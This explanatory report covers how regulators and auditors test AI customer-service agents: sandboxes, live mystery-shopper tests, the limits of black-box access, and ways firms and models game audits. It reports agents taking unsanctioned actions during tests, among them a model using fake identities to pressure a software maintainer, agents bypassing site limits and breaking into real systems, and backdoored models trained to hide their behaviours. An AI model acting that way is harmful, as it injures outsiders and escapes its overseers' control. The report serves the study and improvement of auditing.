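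For an unannounced test, the auditor buys the kettles, waits for delivery and opens a chat as any customer would. She gets whichever version of the agent the retailer is running, and if the retailer is comparing two, her colleague may get the other. Her chats take staff away from real customers, and the retailer may block an account that complains too often. If the agent fails, she can't tell why. But because she tested the live service, she doesn't have to argue that her test resembled it.

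| Setting | Who controls the version | Who knows about the test | What a failure proves | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in a sandbox | The retailer or its vendor | Everyone involved | This copy can fail under the conditions the auditor set | This copy coped with those conditions |
| Supervised trial | The retailer, within the agreed plan | The retailer, the regulator and usually the customers | The agent failed someone even under supervision | The agent served this group well while the regulator watched |
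| Unannounced live test | The retailer or its vendor, without knowing that a test is under way | The auditor | The service failed this simulated customer that day | The service worked for this simulated customer that day |

The agent itself may also recognise a test, in any of the three settings, which a later section covers.

The settings work well in combination. If 3,000 sandbox chats show that the agent ignores requests for "a human being", a few dozen live chats may be enough to confirm that the shop's version does too. Pricing agents are harder to test live because other sellers may respond to the price an auditor posts, which changes what their customers pay. A sandbox is usually the better place to start with these agents.

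### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved it to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had an operating sandbox. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, the category that carries most of the Act's obligations.

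ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces the amended rules. A company and an authority agree on a plan for developing or testing an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The plan can include testing in real-world conditions. The authority gives guidance, looks for risks and checks whether the company's remedies work, and it can suspend the testing if no remedy does. A retailer whose agent already serves customers could therefore probably bring in only a new system or a substantially new version.

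Article 57 does not require simulated customers or adversarial tests, although a company and an authority could put both in their plan. The article is much more specific about what the company gets than about how to test. The company faces no administrative fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for damage to third parties. At the end, the company receives a report on the results, which other authorities must take "positively into account" when they assess whether the system complies. The public sees this report only if both the company and the authority agree.

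Article 58 leaves the detailed arrangements to the European Commission, which published a draft in December 2025. Article 59 lets companies reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain systems that serve the public interest, such as those in health or transport, but a refund agent would not qualify.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox for systems the office supervises, including many whose maker also built the underlying model. These could include a shopping assistant from a large AI company, but generally not a retailer's agent built on another company's model.

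### Real-world testing outside the sandbox

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act let companies test high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox. High-risk systems normally include an agent that assesses loan applicants but not one that handles retail refunds. The company sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the company can treat no reply within 30 days as approval unless national law requires an explicit answer. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

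The 2026 amendments extended these rules beyond the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, to high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*). A new article lets member states allow similar tests for a further group of products under frameworks they write themselves (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60a*).

People must give informed consent before they take part. The *Article 61* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the definition of a test subject as a natural person, so this requirement doesn't cover simulated customers. The rules make no special provision for simulated customers, but they don't seem to exclude them either. Article 60 also lets authorities inspect these tests remotely and without notice. An inspector could arguably use that power to send a simulated borrower to the loan agent,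 although the drafters may have had document checks in mind.

### Schemes in Britain, Singapore and the United States

The FCA runs separate schemes for firms that are still experimenting and firms that are ready to launch. About 20 organisations have joined the current round of its Supercharged Sandbox, which opened in July 2026 and ends on 31 December. According to the FCA's announcement, their projects include safer payments and purchases by AI agents, and Anthropic supplies its Claude models. A firm could use those models to build simulated customers, but it would be testing its own product. The FCA warns on its *Supercharged Sandbox* page that taking part does not indicate approval of a product.

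AI Live Testing is a supervised trial for firms ready to use a system with real customers, according to techUK's *FCA opens second cohort applications for AI live testing* (2026). Firms compete for places, and eight joined the second round in April 2026, including Barclays, Experian, Lloyds Banking Group and UBS. Some of the systems in that round are AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI live testing programme* (2026) reports that testing should finish by the end of 2026, with an evaluation due in early 2027.

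This scheme has an outside tester, which makes adversarial testing more likely. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026) says the testing is provided by Advai, a company that specialises in automated checks of AI systems. But the FCA (2026) describes the help that it and Advai offer as support with governance, risk management and monitoring, so it is unclear whether anyone plays a difficult customer. The evaluation may settle this.

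Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox is closer to an audit. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing, opened it in 2025 to pair businesses that use AI applications with specialist testing firms. It covers AI agents and adversarial risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Simulated counterparties would fit easily into this work. However, businesses join voluntarily, and the scheme aims to improve testing practice and build a market for testers rather than catch offenders.

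The American proposal, the SANDBOX Act, has the least to do with testing. Senator Ted Cruz introduced it in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would let an AI company ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify federal regulations that hold up its product. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would limit them, but the bill is mainly about relief from rules, and a company could get a waiver without testing its product on simulated customers.

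### Market entry or inspection

The usual argument for sandboxes is that everyone learns from them. Marcelin lists better policies for regulators, help with compliance for companies and safer products for consumers. Sandboxes also have practical benefits for auditors. Protection from fines gives a company less reason to hide its agent's worst chats and lets it ask for help with them. The auditor may also get logs, dummy orders and older versions of the agent, none of which she can get through a chat window.

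Critics reply that these schemes exist to get products to market, and the legal texts partly support this view. Article 57 lists five objectives for sandboxes, which include faster access to the EU market but not catching companies that break the rules. The Act's explanation of real-world testing outside sandboxes, on the European Commission's *Recital 141* page, begins with speeding up development and sale, then covers safeguards for the people involved.

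Europe's latest agreement has a similar emphasis. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes for innovative products generally, and Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, approvingly called it a "quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". Member states agreed the text on 4 December. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), it recommends that they keep administrative burdens low, plan how products will reach the market after testing, and have procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm.

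Voluntary entry is a bigger problem for an auditor than any of this wording. A retailer that deliberately stalls customers won't volunteer its agent, so sandbox results are weak evidence about the whole market. Marcelin warns that companies with a choice of countries may also pick the least demanding sandbox.

The critics are right that a sandbox is a poor substitute for inspection, but it can improve later inspections. An authority could keep the scripts that exposed problems in the sandbox and run them, unannounced, against the live service after launch. Companies would have to agree to this when they joined, which might deter some. The greater danger is that a favourable exit report will discourage the authority from inspecting the service again, even after the vendor has replaced the model.

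### Checking a sandbox against the live service

Some firms volunteer for sandbox testing, but authorities also increasingly request access to test environments while investigating a firm, the economics consultancy Oxera writes in *The reality gap*. In an investigation, the sandbox's fidelity, or how closely it matches the live service, affects how much weight the test results carry as evidence. Oxera argues that a perfect copy of a large online platform is often infeasible because its ranking algorithms interact with advertising auctions, changing prices and users' reactions. Privacy law may also require the firm to fill the copy with invented customers, and the investigation's deadlines limit the time available to build it.

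Oxera suggests measuring the mismatch between the sandbox and the live service instead. Investigators would work out which factors best predict the results in each, then compare the two lists. In Oxera's example, a marketplace may be ranking its own products above those of other sellers. Platform ownership has an importance score of 0.35 in the live market but only 0.05 in the sandbox, which suggests that the sandbox does not reproduce the effect. These numbers are illustrative. Oxera sells economic advice to firms, which have an interest in authorities accepting cheaper sandboxes.

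The check is useful, but a mismatch does not show that the firm changed its algorithm. Suppose the marketplace adds the same bonus, b, to the ranking score of each of its own products. Let p be the share of listings that are its own, and V the variance in scores from everything else. If ownership is unrelated to the other factors, the share of the variation in scores that it explains is

b²p(1 − p) / (b²p(1 − p) + V)

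With V = 0.39b², this gives 0.35 when 30% of listings are the platform's own and 0.05 when only 2% are, even though the algorithm and the bonus are the same in both cases. The second figure is lower because the sandbox contains too few of the platform's own products, which the firm can fix by adding more. Oxera does not say how it would calculate importance, but many common measures similarly depend on the mix of data.

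Closely matching importance scores don't guarantee that a sandbox will expose rare failures. The scores summarise ordinary behaviour, so they could agree almost perfectly even if the sandbox lacked the one unusual type of order that makes an agent give out another customer's address. Oxera proposes running separate comparisons for different product categories and checking combinations of factors, which would catch some of these gaps. All these comparisons require data from the live service, and usually only the firm has enough.

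An auditor of a customer service agent can run the same scripts in the sandbox and in the shop. Suppose 2 of 200 varied chats fail in the sandbox and 14 of 200 fail in the shop. If the true failure rates were the same, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time. The auditor can then check which scripts account for the difference. If they all involve old orders, the dummy records are probably too clean, but if they all involve handovers, the cause may be the staff rota rather than the agent.

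### When a test affects outsiders

Tests can also affect people unconnected to the firm or the auditor. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It deliberately left them connected to the internet, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

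In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including submitting forms and working around site restrictions (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Some of the sites belonged to the US government (IANS, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*). Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

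A test can reach the outside world even when its designers believe it is sealed off. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes earlier cases in which three Anthropic models got into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

A simulated customer with a broken kettle poses much less risk than an agent told to hack a network, but an adaptive one that gets nowhere in the chat might try the retailer's other channels, post a public complaint or write to a named employee, as a determined real customer might. The auditor can't use Anthropic's remedy of disconnecting, because she needs to reach the live shop. She can use ordinary software to restrict the program to the retailer's chat window and checkout, so that the restriction doesn't depend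 on the model following instructions. A scripted customer avoids most of the problem because it can't invent new actions.

### Safeguards for a live audit

The auditor needs a spending limit for each order and for the whole audit. A prepaid card works well because the payment fails at the limit whatever the model does. She should also limit the number of chats open at once, since staff time is the retailer's main cost. When testing a pricing agent, she should limit the quantity ordered too, because fifty orders for the same kettle in one afternoon could use up the stock or lead the agent to register a rise in demand.

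Someone outside the audit should be able to tell test orders from real ones. Companies that run real-world tests under the AI Act register them and receive an identification number, but an auditor who gave the retailer that number would reveal the test. Instead, before the first chat, she can give a list of test accounts and planned runs to a third party, such as another authority or a law firm, and add order numbers as she gets them. If the retailer suspects fraud and calls the police, the third party can confirm that the orders are part of an audit. Afterwards, the retailer can use the list to remove the test orders from its sales and complaint figures. The list also makes it hard for the auditor to leave out chats that don't support her case.

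The auditor should reverse whatever effects of the test she can. The EU's rules offer a model. Under *Article 61*, testers must tell participants in a real-world test how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. In the kettle test, the auditor would return the goods, repay any money the simulated customer shouldn't keep and promptly cancel appointments so that real customers can have them. She can't give back the time that staff spent on her chats or undo what a pricing agent may have learned from her orders, so it is better to run a few small tests first and see what they disturb.

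Finally, she needs a stop rule, written in advance, that lists the events that will end a run or the whole audit. These might include any message to someone outside the retailer, a queue above a set length, or an attempt by the program to do something it isn't permitted to do. A person or an automated monitor has to watch for these events. In AISI's test, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the security team noticed them on 28 July through general monitoring that wasn't designed for the test. The team then ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

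The rule for stopping a test early should depend on harm, not on the results so far, because an auditor who stops as soon as she has enough failures makes a false accusation more likely. If the agent gives the simulated customer a real person's address, for example, running another 200 chats to measure how often this happens could expose more people. The auditor should save the transcript, stop the test and tell the retailer, even though this reveals the audit.

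## What can be shown without access to the system's internals

A transcript can prove that the Fresno retailer's agent gave out a stranger's address, but testing can't rule out future disclosures, however many chats pass without one. Most of the debate about black-box access concerns how much this limit matters and whether seeing more of the system would remove it.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that inputs and outputs alone are not enough for a serious audit, and they name five limitations of such black-box access. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had been mainly black-box, and the researchers feared that this would become the norm. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe, that all five points are wrong. However,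 she accepts three of them as facts and denies only that they are faults.

### Five objections and O'Neil's answers

An AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone can test, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that these guesses often miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). An auditor with the weights could calculate how small changes to a message affect the reply, and work towards a message that makes the agent fail. They could also alter the activations directly to look for failures that very few messages would trigger. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. That is a good answer for her own audits, but a mystery shopper has no such data. The retailer's records of past customers count as outside-the-box access,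 so O'Neil is defending an audit with much more access than a chat window provides.

An auditor working through a chat window also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a customer asks to speak to a person and nothing happens, the model may have ignored the request, a filter may have blocked the message, or the transfer tool may have crashed. Logs would usually show which. O'Neil accepts this but thinks an auditor only has to determine whether something is going wrong, and other people can find out where. But a regulator needs to know where the fault is to decide whether to write to the retailer or to the vendor, whose other clients may have the same fault.

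Black-box results depend on the questions the auditor asks, so they can mislead. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased. O'Neil doesn't mind how a system reasons if it consistently passes a battery of tests rather than just one. But if an agent treats Spanish speakers worse only when they complain about deliveries, a battery of tests about broken kettles will miss the bias. The agent's reasoning still matters because auditors might be able to use it to predict what the agent does in cases nobody thought to test.

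Casper and colleagues also distrust black-box explanations. Techniques that vary the input often misidentify the cause of a decision, and a language model's account of its own decision tends not to match the process that produced it. White-box methods can trace a decision through the model, though imperfectly. O'Neil responds that "explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense" and that auditors should test for harm instead. A well-matched paired test can show that customers waited longer because they wrote in Spanish, even though it doesn't explain how this happened. Testing for harm is less useful where the law entitles someone to an explanation, as EU law sometimes does.

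The last disagreement is about repairs. After a black-box audit, a developer can do little more than train the model on the examples it failed, which may not fix the underlying problem. O'Neil considers repairs an engineer's job. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones she could fix. That is a strong argument against letting auditors sell repairs, but someone still has to check whether a repair worked.

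### Past mistreatment and possible harm

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. O'Neil wants to know whether a system mistreated the people it dealt with, and she is right to judge that by outcomes. If the Fresno customer waited 40 minutes, inspecting the model's weights would not change that finding. The retailer's logs would add evidence, because they show how long real customers waited.

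Casper and colleagues are more concerned with whether a system could do something rare or severe. They are right that no finite number of queries can rule this out unless the auditor makes assumptions about untested cases. The rule of three assumes that future customers will resemble the simulated ones. That is reasonable for late handovers, but not for a thief who keeps sending strange messages until one gets him other customers' addresses.

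White-box algorithms, which use a model's weights, are especially good at finding strings of apparent gibberish that break the model and that no ordinary tester would type. But the auditor may not need the retailer's weights to use them. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such an algorithm on an open model and trying the result on the closed one. A regulator could likewise generate strings on an open model and enter them in the retailer's chat window.

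White-box access might also support a claim that a model won't behave in a certain way. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Chatting with the model can't rule this out, even if no example turns up. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit them. This test would probably seldom clear a modern language model, because its activations are likely to contain much more information about a user than affects its answers.

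### What AuditBench found

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) provides better evidence on which tools work. The researchers trained 56 copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, one of which worked better than the other.

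An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. It could chat with the target model, write the target's system prompt and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them described it. The researchers ran each combination of tool and target 16 times.

| Extra tool | What it does | Runs with a correct guess |
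|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | Has the target continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Writes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | Supplies test conversations that Petri has already run | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | Alters the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

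The three best tools were "scaffolded", meaning a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them on the target and gave the investigator the results. Without scaffolding, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools were on average between three and four percentage points worse than ordinary chat. No tool helped much with the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

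These results are more useful to auditors who lack access to the weights than to mystery shoppers. Sheshadri and colleagues count writing the system prompt and starting the target's reply as black-box methods, and a customer can do neither. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, but with scaffolded user sampling it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the model itself invented users who claimed to work there. If a retailer's agent behaved well only towards customers who mentioned being journalists, a tester using the chat window would have the same difficulty discovering it and could not use scaffolded user sampling.

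Every model in the benchmark had something hidden in it, so the success rates also don't measure how often an investigator would accuse a model with nothing hidden.

Implanted behaviours may be a poor guide to those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. Scaffolded text completion was right in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document is close to what those models had learned to do. But nobody normally trains a service agent to deny that it pushes vouchers, and it will push them openly, which may make the behaviour easier to find than an implanted one. The cause may also be a sentence in the retailer's instructions rather than something in the model. The success rate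 in a retail audit could therefore be higher or lower than in the benchmark. The ranking of the tools may also differ, since it changed with the training method within the benchmark.

### Whether more access can replace more data

In an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. The successful team had two advantages, so the result doesn't show which one it needed. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) separate such advantages by varying how much of a model the auditor sees, how many queries she makes, and the size of the neural network, or probe, she trains to analyse the answers.

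Their first task was to estimate how unfair a model is, for 1,650 small classifiers. The fairness gap is the difference between the average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether Spanish speakers wait longer should likewise ask for more chats before asking for the model's weights.

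Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries the auditor made. It rose by 0.08 on average with access to the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the internal layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. The middle layer added almost nothing. In a sandbox where the retailer relays messages between the auditor and the agent, an auditor who sees only the transcripts might therefore be unable to tell that the retailer had tampered with them.

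For detecting lies by four language models, one internal layer was worth more than a great deal of data.

| What the auditor has | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts and one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But these probes were trained on models instructed to lie, and they did far worse on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie the probes on two of the models scored slightly below 0.50. Extra training data usually made this problem worse, perhaps because the probe learned more about the particular lies in its training set. A regulator shouldn't count on such a probe to show that a service agent "knew" a refund was available when it said otherwise.

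The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, so they can't tell an auditor how many chats to run. They do suggest that a rule requiring a fixed level of access for every audit would be wasteful for some claims and inadequate for others. (Cen and Alur had earlier treated black-box access as the minimum for any audit.)

### Grading access and independence

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. They designed the levels for companies that build the most advanced models.

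| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and some company documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Some view of the internals, sample logs, records of decisions and wide staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
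| 3 | Years | Weights, training data and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat |

They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

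A mystery shopping test doesn't reach level 1, because the auditor can't switch off filters or interview staff. It is still better than level 1 in one respect, because the auditor tests the version the public uses and doesn't have to rely on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues expect level 1 auditors to take most of what a company tells them at face value, and auditors don't check that the model they examined is the public one until level 2.

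Access to a system's internals also doesn't protect against a biased auditor or forged records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor uses the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own reports, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

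Shared models matter because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the agent and the auditor's model each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

chance that both miss it = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two AI systems each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, both systems miss about 5% of faults. Using values they chose, including that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit using a second agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. Other plausible values give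 results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and nobody has measured the actual figure.

A regulator running the Fresno test would score 3 for control. But if she uses a model to grade her transcripts, she could score no more than 1 for shared components, because she doesn't know which model the retailer uses and the scheme doesn't let her assume that it differs from the grader. She can avoid this by using a simple program to time the handover instead. She also makes her own recording, which the retailer can't alter. The retailer may suspect that she altered it herself, so she should deposit a digital fingerprint of each transcript with the third party that holds her list of test orders.

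Authentic records can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state what each record covers and what it leaves out. For instance, a retailer's authentic web chat logs are not evidence of how its telephone agent behaves.

### How withheld examples changed a review

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Reviewers from METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI, read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called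 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based the review solely on the internal report, so they changed their view by reading a document, without access to the weights. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

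METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access contributed.

The terms of access can matter as much as how deep the access goes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

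Readers of such reviews must also trust the reviewer's judgement about evidence they can't see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while AI companies make few claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Verification is easier in consumer protection, where anyone can check whether a person joined the chat within 15 minutes.

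### The least access each claim needs

An auditor is probably most likely to go beyond her evidence when she makes claims about intent. An agent that stalls every customer may be following the retailer's instructions, or the vendor may have trained it to keep conversations going without thinking about refunds. White-box access is little help, since the weights don't record why anyone built the agent that way. Emails, instructions and internal test results might show the reason. If the retailer's own tests revealed the stalling in March and it launched the agent unchanged in April, that is good evidence that the retailer knew about the problem.

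To check a claim that a fault is fixed, the auditor can rerun the chats that failed, but the retailer may have fixed the agent's replies only for those wordings. New wordings are a better test, though she can't show that the cause is gone unless she knows what it was.

| Claim | Least access that can support it | What more access would add |
|---|---|---|
| A breach occurred | Black-box: a transcript, plus a bank or telephone record if the agent promised a refund or a call | Staffing plans and instructions, where the duty is only to make a good-faith effort |
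| How common it is | Black-box for simulated customers; outside-the-box, through complete logs, for real ones | Version histories, which show how long each rate applied |
| Why it happened | Outside-the-box: instructions, tool logs and records of changes | White-box tests, if the fault lies in the model itself |
| Who intended it | Outside-the-box: internal messages, test results and staff interviews | Almost nothing from white-box access |
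| Whether it is fixed | Black-box for the known failure; outside-the-box for its cause | White-box searches for rare triggers, though without a guarantee |

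## How firms and models can game a test

A transcript supports a claim about real customers only if the agent treated the auditor as it treats them. The retailer may recognise the auditor and give her better service, or it may have read the test in advance and tuned its agent to it. The model may also recognise a test without anyone at the retailer intending it to. A good disguise can keep the retailer from recognising the auditor, but it doesn't help if the retailer has already seen the questions.

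### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

American regulators used to check a car's emissions mainly by running it on rollers in a laboratory, through a fixed and published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected this test. The software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully when these readings matched the laboratory procedure but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

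Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads instead of testing them in a laboratory. The two Volkswagens among them far exceeded the emissions limit. The measurements didn't show why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but California's regulator tested the recalled cars and found that the repair had done little. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels.

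A week after its accusation, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car in conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. It also kept the published laboratory test. Carmakers still knew the limit they had to meet, but could no longer predict every condition in which the EPA would check it.

Testing a service agent in a sandbox is like testing a car in a laboratory, and an unannounced chat is like testing it on the road. Live testing is safe from this kind of cheating only while the firm can't identify the tester. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a case, reported by Reuters in 2025, in which Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam adverts. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came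 up. This made the platform look cleaner to the regulators and saved Meta the cost of checking all its adverts. Similarly, a retailer that noticed a suspicious run of complaints about kettles could fix how its agent handles refunds for kettles but not for other products.

### Fair answers for the auditor only

If a firm knows which queries come from the auditor, it can answer those fairly and treat everyone else as it likes. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one channel to the firm can't detect this if the altered answers meet the fairness threshold, because they look exactly like those of a fair system.

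The firm may need to change very few of them. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who measures the gap between two groups and tolerates a certain amount. The least number of answers the firm has to alter is

(true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a firm can hide one percentage point of the gap by altering two answers. In the earlier test of English and Spanish speakers, the gap was 8 points over 200 pairs. The retailer could reduce it to a tolerated 5 points by moving six Spanish speakers up the queue.

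One defence is to plant canaries, queries whose honest answer the auditor already knows, perhaps because a colleague asked the same thing as an ordinary customer. Suppose the firm alters m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a chance q of passing for an ordinary query. The chance of catching the firm is then

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

If it alters 6 of 400 answers, 20 perfectly disguised canaries catch it only 26% of the time.

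Godinot and colleagues therefore hide the audit inside a larger set of queries. The firm might have to answer 4,000 queries and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them, using encryption that hides her selection from the firm. The firm has to narrow the gap across all 4,000, and by more than before, in case the gap is wider among the 400 than among the rest. If it has to falsify 4% of its answers instead of 1.5%, the auditor has a 56% chance of catching it with the same 20 canaries.

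This method would work well for loan applications, which a lender can score in a batch, but poorly for a chat, where the customer's third message depends on the agent's second reply. The auditor also needs the power to make the firm take part. The canaries still depend on someone being able to get an honest answer by posing as a customer, so the method strengthens mystery shopping but can't replace it.

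Another defence uses the auditor's knowledge of the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor starts with a set of models that a firm might plausibly use for the task, and becomes suspicious if the answers fit none of them. For example, if one retailer transfers every tester in time while every other retailer transfers about 90% of customers in time, the auditor has reason to look further, though that retailer may just be good at it.

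A firm can also answer honestly and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the changed model must still give the same answers, since the auditor might ask again. The remaining risk is how much the audited quantity, such as the gap between groups, could vary among all the models that fit those answers. A simple scoring formula leaves little room for such variation. With a language model, the firm could probably preserve the replies to 300 old chats and change almost any other behaviour, which is a good reason for the auditor to test it again with new chats.

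Asking the agent to explain its decision doesn't help much. In 2020 Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan described the "bouncer problem". A nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his race can blame the man's shoes. The man can't detect the lie from his own case, because a rule about shoes would also explain the refusal. He might detect it by finding someone who got in wearing the same shoes. Likewise, an auditor who wants to know why her customer didn't get a refund should send a second customer to whom the stated reason also applies, although a firm that recognises them both can treat them in a way that fits its explanation.

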